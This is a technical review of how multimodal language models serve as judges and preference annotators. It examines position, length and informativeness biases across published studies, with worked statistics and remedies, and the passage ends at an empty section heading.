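# Biases of multimodal language models as preference annotators and judges

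## How a multimodal model is used as a judge, and what counts as a bias

A multimodal judge is an AI model that takes in text together with images, audio or video and evaluates another model's response. Developers use such judges because most requests to an AI system have no single correct answer. A photograph, for example, can be described well in many ways, and a program that matches strings cannot tell good descriptions from bad ones. Human raters can, but they are slow and expensive. Developers use a judge's verdicts to rank competing systems and to label training data for new models. A judge used for labeling is called an annotator.

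The practice of using models as judges developed with text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace human raters of chatbot answers. In comparisons where both raters picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### One item, from question to verdict

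In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an open model to judge answers about images. One of their training examples has all the usual parts of a judging task. The image shows a small train in a park, and the question is "What are the specifics visible in the image?" Response A describes a train with six cars on a small track, with potted plants nearby. Response B describes four red cars on a track in a park, also with potted plants. The judge receives the image, the question, both responses and a prompt with instructions to be fair and unbiased, choose the better answer and explain its reasoning with specific details.

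The model learns to give its verdict first, in this case B, and then its reasons. It explains that the train has four cars, so A's count is wrong, and that both responses mention the plants and the park, but B avoids some needless repetition. Many prompts ask for the reasons before the verdict. In the default prompt of Zheng and colleagues, the judge first writes a short explanation comparing the responses, then prints A, B, or C for a tie.

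Most judging prompts also list criteria. The prompt in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), a work on aligning models that read images, lists helpfulness, visual faithfulness (the picture must support every factual claim) and ethical considerations. It adds that a longer response is not necessarily better, and that the judge should penalise answers that rely on general knowledge when the question requires looking at the image. The text-only prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then tells the judge not to let order, length or the assistants' names affect the result. Rewarding detail while ignoring length is somewhat contradictory, since more detailed answers are usually longer.

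### Comparing, scoring and ranking

Choosing between A and B is a pairwise comparison. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a number. In the train example, the four-car answer also gets a pointwise score of 85. The faults given in the analysis are that it calls the train "traveling" when the train is stationary, and that it leaves out a building and a wooden fence. These faults didn't come up in the comparison because A has them too. A poor answer can therefore win a pairwise comparison, because it only has to beat the other response.

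In pairwise comparison, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs per question and twenty make 190. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it may miss small differences between two responses, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative ones when the judge model changes. In a third format, the judge ranks several responses at once. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of multimodal judges, tested all three formats. The judge may also receive a reference answer. In mathematics, this reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 passed wrong answers as correct from 14 of 20 under the default prompt to 3 of 20.

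In practice the formats overlap. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses all three, but its judge outputs two scores for a comparison, and a short script sorts the scores to produce a ranking.

Scores and pairwise verdicts can also differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of good text answers, with 50 comparisons per pair and 50 scorings of each answer. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by a mean of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When asked to compare the answers, the same judges still often picked a winner, and a verdict of "B is better" doesn't show the size of the margin.

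### From verdict to training label

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To build these pairs, Xiong and colleagues have the model in training, called the policy, write several responses to a question about an image. The judge then compares every response with every other in both orders, so five responses require twenty comparisons. Each response's total is the credit it earned against the other responses minus the credit they earned against it. The response with the highest total is labelled chosen, and the one with the lowest is labelled rejected.

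*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes two ways to use such pairs. The first trains a reward model, which gives any response a single number r. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises this probability across all the pairs, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher rewards. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy itself, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Neither method uses the judge's reasons. A response chosen for counting the cars correctly gets the same label as one chosen only for its length,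 so a judge's bias can reach the model trained on its labels.

### Random error and bias

Random error and bias in a judge need different corrections. Random error is variation in the judge's verdicts when it is given the same item more than once. A bias is a shift in verdicts tied to a feature that should not matter, such as which response came first in the prompt.

Yagubyan measured the scatter as a flip rate, the share of the 50 runs that departed from the majority verdict. The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median question had a flip rate of 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20% with each. On average, a majority vote of eleven runs was enough to recover the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. These figures come from two older models judging text-only tasks, on pairs of responses that Yagubyan chose to be close.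 Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so some of the apparent scatter may be position bias.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge does not remove a bias and can strengthen it. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the runs are independent, the majority vote of eleven runs will favor the longer answer about 75% of the time.

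Whether a feature of an answer should affect the verdict depends on the judging criteria. A judge told to reward detail is following instructions when it favours a fuller answer. Evidence of a length bias must show that the judge rewards words that add nothing.

Some cases fit neither description well. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models label how figuratively or literally a sentence used an idiom. The models were supposed to judge the sentence alone, but sometimes a picture accompanied it. Adding a picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. The researchers expected the pictures to pull labels toward what they showed, but when the two pictures led to different labels, the difference was in the expected direction only 37% of the time. Agreement with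 human annotators stayed near 54% throughout. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the changes, because the models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word. An irrelevant feature therefore changed many individual labels without pulling them toward its content, and these changes were not visible in the overall agreement rate. Labelling idioms is a different task from comparing answers, but an average could hide the same problem there.

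### Two kinds of test

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted two tests from software engineering that now underlie much of the work on judge bias. In an invariance test, the experimenter changes something irrelevant in the input, and the output should not change. For instance, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not alter the sentiment a model assigns to the tweet. In a directional expectation test, the experimenter makes a change that should affect the output in a known way. If "You are lame." is added to the end of the tweet, the assigned sentiment should not become more positive. Neither test needs a human to label the right answer, because both only compare one output with another.

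In the train example, the four-car answer should still win if the experimenter swaps the two responses or pads the six-car answer with filler. If the experimenter deletes the picture, the judge no longer has a reason to prefer four cars to six, so a confident verdict must be based on something else. If the experimenter replaces the picture with one of a six-car train, the verdict should reverse.

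*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) quantifies both tests using pointwise scores from 1 to 10. When the image or the question is removed or mismatched, the score should drop, and the measure is the drop as a share of the largest possible drop. A fall from 9 to 3 is six of eight possible points, or 0.75. When the change is harmless, such as a mild alteration of the image that preserves its meaning, the score should stay the same, and the measure is one minus the shift as a share of the largest possible shift. A move from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

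A judge has to do well on both measures. Lee and colleagues call a judge "discerning" if its scores change only when a change in meaning justifies it, and "volatile" if they change whatever is altered. A judge that gives every response a 7 has the opposite failure, yet it passes every invariance test. Omar and colleagues concede that a judge could pass their own test without reading its input.

### Three biases from text judges

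Zheng and colleagues named the three biases that researchers studying multimodal judges later adopted. The first is position bias. To measure it, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two very similar answers, and then had models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. To counter the bias, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed.

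Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a preference for longer answers whatever their quality. In one test, GPT-4 rephrased the numbered lists in 23 answers without adding information, and the rephrased items were placed before the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 8.7%. All these models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges, though the design of the tests is less dated.

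Zheng and colleagues' data on self-enhancement bias, also called self-preference, were inconclusive. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But the judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. More data would have helped, but an invariance test for authorship also requires rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

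### What images and sound add

A text judge works only with text, but a multimodal judge must also check written claims against an image. It cannot tell from the wording alone whether "six cars" or "four red cars" is correct. Lee and colleagues contrast this with ordinary question answering, where a model can often reach the right answer from patterns in the text alone. A judge has to verify that the response fits both the question and the image, and if it guesses, it endorses unchecked claims.

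This can go wrong in several ways. The judge may misread the picture and count six cars where there are four. It may read the picture correctly but still accept the false claim, perhaps because the response is fluent. Or it may ignore the picture, which is called modality neglect, and choose between the two responses based on their wording.

The judge's written analysis is weak evidence of which of these happened, because a sentence such as "the image shows four cars" may come from the image or from the response under review. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem in a text judge. GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280 when asked directly to add up a bookshop bill. When it judged a response that claimed $295, it wrote out the sum of 100, 90 and 90 and arrived at 295.

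Sound and video add evidence that unfolds over time. The analysis of the train picture called the train stationary, which a single photograph can hardly establish. A few seconds of video could, if the judge took in enough of the frames. A transcript of speech leaves out the tone of voice, so a judge that relies on the words can miss what the question was about. When an any-to-any model, one that both takes in and produces several media, answers with a picture or a recording, the judge has to look at or listen to the response before it can compare anything.

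## Favouring a candidate for its place in the prompt

Position bias is a tendency to choose a candidate because of its place in the prompt. Judging each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did, gives two measures of it. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the same candidate wins both times. First-place share is the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that go to the candidate shown first. Since every candidate is shown first once, a judge that favours neither position has a first-place share of 50%.

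Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of candidates in both orders. It picks the same candidate both times in 70 pairs, whichever candidate comes first in 24, and whichever comes second in 6. Its consistency is 70%. In each of the 70 consistent pairs, the winner comes first in one of the two orders, so the first position wins once. It wins twice in each of the 24 pairs, for a total of 70 + 48 = 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%.

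If the 30 inconsistent pairs had split 15 and 15, consistency would still be 70%, but the first-place share would be 50%. A judge that chooses by coin toss also has a first-place share of 50%, and its consistency is 50%. Low consistency can therefore come from random error, which repeated queries in a fixed order would reveal.

Order also affects accuracy. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025), which studies judges that learn while in use, reports pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. If 60 of the 70 consistent verdicts above are right, pair accuracy is 60%. If the other 30 pairs each have a clearly better answer, the judge is right about each of them in exactly one order. Judging every pair once in a random order would then give an average accuracy of 60 + 15 = 75%, with 15 of those points due to luck with the order.

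### Thirteen judges of charts

In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as judges of text about charts. They used about 1,100 open-ended questions from one dataset and two sets of about 1,200 captions from another. In the pairwise task, the judge compared an answer from Gemini 1.0 Pro with one from Claude 3 Haiku on correctness, informativeness, relevance or overall quality. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic supplied the reference verdicts.

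The researchers measured position bias as the share of verdicts that changed when the candidates swapped places, or 100% minus consistency. Their length bias figure reflects how strongly a judge's wrong choices were associated with answer length. They computed both for the ten models that followed the required output format more than half the time.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by swap (%) | Length bias (%) |
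|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.8 | 21.5 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 35.9 | 24.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 39.6 | 76.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 42.5 | 21.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6-8B | 45.5 | 37.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 50.6 | 27.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-3.8B | 59.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.9 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 79.2 | 64.3 |

LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with the reference verdicts more often than any other judge did, at 77% to 80% depending on the dataset, but it also had the highest length bias. A swap test cannot reveal length bias, because a judge that always picks the longer answer will pick the same one in either order.

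LLaVA-Next agreed with the references about 75% of the time but changed 77% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. A changed verdict can match a fixed reference in at most one of the two orders, so a judge that changes 77% of its verdicts can average at most 61.5% agreement across both. If the two figures describe the same comparisons, part of the 75% must come from the order in which the judge saw the answers.

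The swap figures include random error, and they don't show which place a judge favoured. The models are also small and date from early 2025 or before.

### Newer judges, and candidates that are images

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested more recent judges on 616 pairs of edited images. Each judge saw the original picture, the instruction and two attempts at the edit. When the two attempts switched places, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 89.9% of its preferences, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 84.6% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 79.6%. VIEScore, an older scoring scheme that runs on GPT-4o, kept 68.8%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9% of its verdicts.

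Repeating the queries without a swap reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Even for Qwen3.5-Plus, which had the highest of these rates, random error explains only a small part of its reversals after a swap. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed 45.5% of verdicts after a swap and 1.2% on a plain repeat.

In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had small open models pick the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts, and rotated each set through three orders. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected from an even spread, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it chose the first image in every order and so picked each of the three images once, although human raters had scored them 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preference for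 the first image remained when Seo replaced the labels A, B and C with arbitrary codes, and when the model no longer had to rank all the images.

The larger Qwen3-VL-8B picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, close to an even share, but its choice changed with the order of the images on 43.0% of prompts. Seo used greedy decoding, so sampling noise can't explain these changes. A developer who checked only how often the judge picked the first image would have missed the problem.

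Judges differ in whether they favour the first or the second candidate. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the comparisons of text summaries in which a judge's verdict depended on order. In 794 of 908 such cases, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second place, by 273 cases to 27, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so more weakly, by 68 to 38. Among audio judges, *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip and SpeechJudge the second.

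A judge's flip rate can vary a good deal between datasets. In *AesRM* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for comparing videos flipped on 29.89% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.44% in another.

Some published figures for position bias do not directly measure how often a judge favours a position. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language judges in 25 languages and defined position bias as the difference in accuracy between the original order and the reversed one. Averaged over two datasets, this difference ranged among the open models from 2.24 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 30.88 for InternVL-3.5-2B. Among the more accurate closed models, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest difference and Grok-4.1-Fast had a very large one.

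A large gap is good evidence of bias, but a small one may not show that a judge is unbiased. If the better answers are evenly divided between A and B, a judge that always says A is right half the time in either order, so the gap is zero. On the chart questions in this benchmark, every open model had a gap of 6.2 points or less. That doesn't contradict the much higher figures in the earlier chart study, because that study counted changed verdicts.

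### Reasoning before the verdict

The best evidence on whether reasoning reduces order sensitivity is for text only. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models with and without their thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Its bias tests used the 4-billion-parameter model and 1,000 samples from RewardBench, a benchmark of text response pairs. Average consistency after a swap rose from 83.36% without thinking to 91.27% with it.

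The gain varied by task. Consistency rose from 76.44% to 96.40% on reasoning problems and from 72.81% to 80.04% on difficult chat, but was 95.25% in both modes on ordinary chat. A likely explanation is that a judge that has worked out the answer itself no longer needs to rely on order, which helps most on tasks with a definite answer. Both modes used random sampling, so some of the remaining inconsistency is probably noise. For this model, thinking took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as a direct verdict, depending on the task.

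It isn't clear how much of this carries over to images. Longer reasoning can't help a judge that has misread the picture, and may just repeat the misreading at length. In their multilingual study, Laskar and colleagues found that two Qwen3-VL judges became 2.2% and 4% less accurate when they gave no reason for their verdict, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

### Remedies and their costs

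The simplest remedy is to randomise the order, which requires no extra judgements. If two systems are equally good and one always comes first, the invented judge from the start of this section picks that system in 35 of the consistent pairs and 24 of the others, or 59 out of 100. With a random order, its expected score is 50. The individual verdicts are no better, however. Chance now decides 30 of the 100 pairs, so a developer who trains on these verdicts gets 30 random labels.

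Judging both orders identifies those 30 pairs but doubles the number of calls. If each candidate must appear in every place, the number of calls grows with the number of candidates. On Seo's hardware, a single choice took a median of 3.5 seconds and three rotations took 10.6.

When a judge's preference changes with the order of the responses, the developer must decide how to count the pair. Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie, which keeps every item in the evaluation. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) averaged the judge's preference scores over the two orders, which also keeps every item and cancels out a bias towards one place. The labelling method of Xiong and colleagues adds up wins and losses over both orders. If the judge picks whichever response comes first, each response gets one win and one loss, so their totals stay the same.

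With three or more candidates, the judge can choose once for each rotation of their order, with each choice counted as a vote. For Qwen3-VL-4B, voting raised the average human rating of the chosen image from 0.770 to 0.795. A random choice would have scored 0.730. CLIP, an older model that scores each image separately on how well it matches a text, reached 0.799.

A tie is of little use as a training label because a preference pair needs a winner, so developers who build training data tend to drop inconsistent pairs. Huang and colleagues measured how dropping them affects agreement with human preferences. In the table below, "decided" means the judge named a winner, and "right" means human raters preferred the same edit.

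| Judge | Decided, one order (%) | Right, of those (%) | Kept, both orders agree (%) | Right, of those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6 | 88.5 | 76.7 | 91.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7 | 87.8 | 79.4 | 92.8 |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o) | 94.3 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.1 | 49.9 | 31.1 | 36.7 |

Four of the five judges look more accurate after the filter, but it also removes correct verdicts. For every 100 pairs, it removed about six wrong verdicts and twelve right ones from Kimi K2.5. It removed more than two thirds of Qwen3.5-Plus's pairs, and most of the remaining verdicts were wrong. If a judge gives the same verdict in both orders, order did not decide that verdict, but the judge can still be consistently wrong for other reasons.

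Dropping inconsistent pairs also changes the mix of items, because pairs of similar quality are more likely to be dropped. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias in text judges is strongest when the candidates are of similar quality. The link was weaker in Seo's image sets, where Qwen3-VL-4B changed its choice on 62.8% of prompts in the third with the closest ratings and on 53.6% in the third with the widest spread.

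The filter also removes more examples of the tasks on which the judge is least consistent, which leaves fewer of them for training. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of the four kinds of task that Jayarao and colleagues used and runs their judge with thinking turned off. At the consistency rates they report, ordinary chat would rise from 25% to 28.6% of the data, while difficult chat would fall to 21.8% and reasoning to 22.9%.

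Rankings also depend on how the developer treats inconsistent pairs. Suppose one system wins 60 of the invented judge's 70 consistent pairs. If the 30 inconsistent pairs count as ties, each worth half a win, the system scores 75%. Dropping them raises the score to 86%, which makes the gap between the systems look wider than it is.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on the judge. Seo found that Qwen3-VL-4B made the same choice in all three orders on 40.3% of prompts. On those prompts its choices were rated 0.141 above a random choice, and on the rest, which the filter removed, they were rated 0.030 below it. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the removed choices were still rated 0.068 above random. A developer who kept the same filter after upgrading the judge would mostly discard good labels.

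Correcting for position bias doesn't make a judge able to tell the candidates apart. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) asked professional designers to compare pairs of AI-generated posters, logos and similar work, then ran six open vision-language judges on the same pairs with a correction for position bias. None exceeded 55% agreement with the majority of five designers.

Another option is to train the judge. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark in which judges compare the outputs of computer-vision methods, includes a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, tuned with direct preference optimization. The two responses in each training pair contain the same sentence of evidence and differ only in the letter they choose. The pairs cover every rotation of the options, so the right letter changes between rotations and training does not reward always choosing the last option. The tuned judge gained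 10.6 points of accuracy and chose the last option less often. This method requires labelled comparisons and access to the model's weights, which rules it out for most users of closed models, but it adds no extra calls after training.

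## Favouring longer and more detailed answers

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that tends to choose them isn't necessarily biased. In an early study of text judges, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model had written to the same prompt. When the word counts differed enough, GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer answer, but the researchers noted that the longer answers might also have been more helpful.

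Controlling what the extra words contain can separate the two explanations. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026), which is not the chart study of the same name, did this for five text judges. In one test, the longer answer was an expanded version of the shorter one and was no better in quality. In the other, the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, so the longer answer was more complete. Three judges favoured the expanded answers, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while a Claude model leaned slightly against them, at −0.12. All four identified the complete answer in at least 88% of the truncation pairs, so a judge can reliably detect missing content and still reward padding.

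### Padding with the meaning unchanged

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal judges favour padded answers. Its benchmark covers assistance for blind and low-vision people, with questions about short videos. Judges compared a reference answer with a redundant version that had the same meaning but was about 114 to 138 characters longer, and they saw each pair in both orders. The last column of the table below gives the remaining cases, where the verdict depended on the order.

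| Judge | Longer answer both times (%) | Shorter answer both times (%) | Followed the order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9 | 68.0 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 78.8 | 17.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.2 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.2 | 13.0 | 56.8 |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 52.5 | 14.4 | 33.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.7 | 10.3 | 23.0 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 80.3 | 3.5 | 16.2 |

The two closed models rarely preferred padded answers, but most of the small open ones often did. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of 30.2% looks moderate only because its verdict changed with the order of the answers in more than half the pairs. In the remaining pairs, it chose the longer answer 70% of the time.

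Pure padding is easy for a judge to discount, however. Longer answers usually add facts, some of which may be wrong, and a judge that has learned to ignore repetition can still favour an answer because of a false detail.

### Separating detail from length

Work on text had already suggested that length is partly a stand-in for content. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that split an answer's win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. The analysis attributed most of the advantage of longer answers to information mass.

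In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied how judges treat answers whose extra information contradicts an image. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples, and informativeness bias as the degree to which a judge favours a more informative answer over a correct one.

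In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, and the image shows a park bench. Answer A explains that the name isn't visible. Answer B gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human raters chose A, but the judge chose B because it gave a specific name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the image has no sign identifying the park.

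To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues began with pairs in which human raters had already chosen the better answer. They gave GPT-4o the question and both answers, but not the image, and asked which answer was more informative. This divides the pairs into two groups. In aligned pairs, the answer that humans preferred is also the more informative one. In misleading pairs, humans preferred the less informative answer, usually because the other contains an error. With Acc standing for the percentage of pairs on which the judge agrees with the human raters, the three measures are:

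Informativeness bias = Acc(aligned pairs) − Acc(misleading pairs)

Length bias = Acc(preferred answer is longer) − Acc(preferred answer is shorter)

Image reliance = Acc(with the image) − Acc(without the image)

A judge that always picks the more informative answer gets every aligned pair right and every misleading pair wrong, so its bias is 100 points. Bias has to be read together with accuracy, because a judge that picks at random has a bias of zero.

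The researchers used two benchmarks. The first was the pairwise part of Chen and colleagues' *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, with 7,756 pairs. The second was VL-RewardBench, whose 1,247 pairs were hard enough to make several smaller models fail. These are the results for five judges on the first benchmark:

| Judge | Right on aligned pairs (%) | Right on misleading pairs (%) | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
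|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest judges in the study from 2025.

### How the mix of pairs sets the score

Misleading pairs make up 32% of the first benchmark, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3, or about 66%. If half the pairs were misleading, the same judge's accuracy would be 0.5 × 85.3 + 0.5 × 26.3, or about 56%, not much better than guessing. Zou and colleagues confirmed the effect by discarding aligned pairs until the two groups were equal in size, which lowered the judges' accuracy to around 55%.

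A program that always picked the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would score 68% on the original mix. None of the eight judges in the study beat that with a standard prompt. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.6%.

The same figures show that correctness had little effect on GPT-4o's choice. It picked the more informative answer in 85.3% of pairs where that answer was right and in 73.7% of pairs where it was wrong, a difference of 11.6 percentage points.

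Datasets also vary in how often the preferred answer is the longer one. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that this was true of 31.5% of the multimodal preference pairs in POVID, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. A judge that always picked the longer answer would therefore score poorly on POVID and fairly well on RLHF-V. Developers comparing judges should report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is preferred and pairs where the shorter one is, or at least state the proportion of each.

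### Taking the image away

A judge that relies on the image should be less accurate without it. When the image was removed, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.45% to 65.46% on the first benchmark and from 61.12% to 57.92% on VL-RewardBench. The largest loss among the six models in this test was 4.02 points, for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B on VL-RewardBench. Two LLaVA models were slightly more accurate on the first benchmark without the image. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images".

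That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because image reliance is a net figure. If the image corrects ten verdicts in a hundred and makes nine others wrong, the score rises by only one point, although the image changed nineteen verdicts.

The researchers' breakdown suggests that something like this happened. Images helped more on misleading pairs than on aligned ones for every model and both benchmarks. Removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. That increase equals the image's benefit on misleading pairs minus its benefit on aligned pairs. If a judge had this 18.6-point gap and gained 3 points overall from the image, on a benchmark with 32% misleading pairs, the image would add almost 16 points on the misleading pairs and subtract about 3 on the rest. The overall gain would therefore understate how much the judge uses the image.

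The test result also depends on how easily a judge can identify the better answer from the text alone. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, point out that in curated preference pairs the visually correct answer is usually also the more fluent one. A judge can then choose correctly from the text, so its accuracy isn't enough to tell whether it also used the image. A small loss of accuracy therefore partly reflects the benchmark.

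### Equalising the lengths

More informative answers tend to be longer, so what looks like informativeness bias might be length bias. To check, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or rewording its content, with strict instructions to add no new information. They kept only the pairs whose answers then differed in length by no more than about five words.

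On the first benchmark, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's from 52.9 to 40.2, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. LLaVA-1.6-34B's fell the most, from 60.2 to 36.7. About a quarter of GPT-4o's bias disappeared along with the difference in length.

The remaining figure may be somewhat too high. Padding makes an answer worse to read, and a judge that penalises repetition will score it lower. Since the padded answer is usually the less informative one, this would push the judge towards the more informative answer for a reason unrelated to detail. The test still shows that making answers equally long won't remove the problem. It gives weaker support to the researchers' claim that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias, because length and informativeness occur together in ordinary answers and either could account for part of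 the other's effect.

### Can the measure be trusted?

In this study, GPT-4o both labelled which answers were more informative and served as a judge. The labelling prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, depth and conciseness as criteria alongside detail, which is close to asking which answer looks better to someone who can't see the image. When GPT-4o later judges the same pair and agrees with its earlier label, the measured bias may partly reflect GPT-4o's general preferences.

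Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by having people compare 100 pairs from each benchmark on the same criteria, also without images. People and GPT-4o agreed on 91% of pairs in one benchmark and 94% in the other. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 and 0.88. So the labels don't merely reflect a quirk of GPT-4o. But the check can't show that they capture detail rather than overall appeal, because the people followed the same broad criteria. GPT-4o also had the largest bias of the five judges in the table, though the other four, which did no labelling, still had biases of 29.5 to 52.9 points.

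Errors in the human labels can also make a perfect judge appear biased, because the measure treats human raters as unbiased and, by definition, right on 100% of both groups. Suppose the more informative answer is really better in 80 of 100 pairs, and raters mislabel 15% of pairs at random. Their labels will favour the less informative answer in 29 pairs, 12 of them by mistake. A perfect judge will appear to be right on only 17 of those 29 pairs (59%), but on 68 of the other 71 (96%), giving it a measured informativeness bias of 37 points.

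The researchers found many labelling errors and reviewed the data by hand to correct them before running their tests. In one faulty pair, the raters had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags over one that described too many to count, although the image clearly showed far more than 27. Mislabelling alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's result, because a perfect judge would score 26.3% on misleading pairs only if nearly three quarters of them were mislabelled.

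Raters may also share the judges' taste for length, which would have the opposite effect. If people choose a longer but worse answer, a judge that makes the same mistake gets credit for it, and the measured bias comes out too low. There is some evidence that raters do share this taste. *WildVision* (2024) found that users voting online between two models' answers about images leaned slightly towards the longer answer when the difference in length was large. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogues, human raters had a length bias of 12.9%, against 17.3% for model judges. According to the informativeness study, aligning a judge with human preferences carries over human biases too.

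Finally, the two groups of pairs may differ in difficulty. Misleading pairs often depend on one small visual error, such as a wrong colour, while an aligned pair may contain an answer that is poor in several ways. A judge with weak vision and no preference for detail would then do worse on misleading pairs. But difficulty alone can lower accuracy only to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o scores 26.3% on misleading pairs, so it must prefer some feature of the wrong answers. Difficulty could account for at most 35 of its 59 points of bias, and for at most 19 of Phi-4-multimodal's 29.5. The preference might also be for features that accompany detail, such as a confident tone.

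### Answering correctly and choosing wrongly

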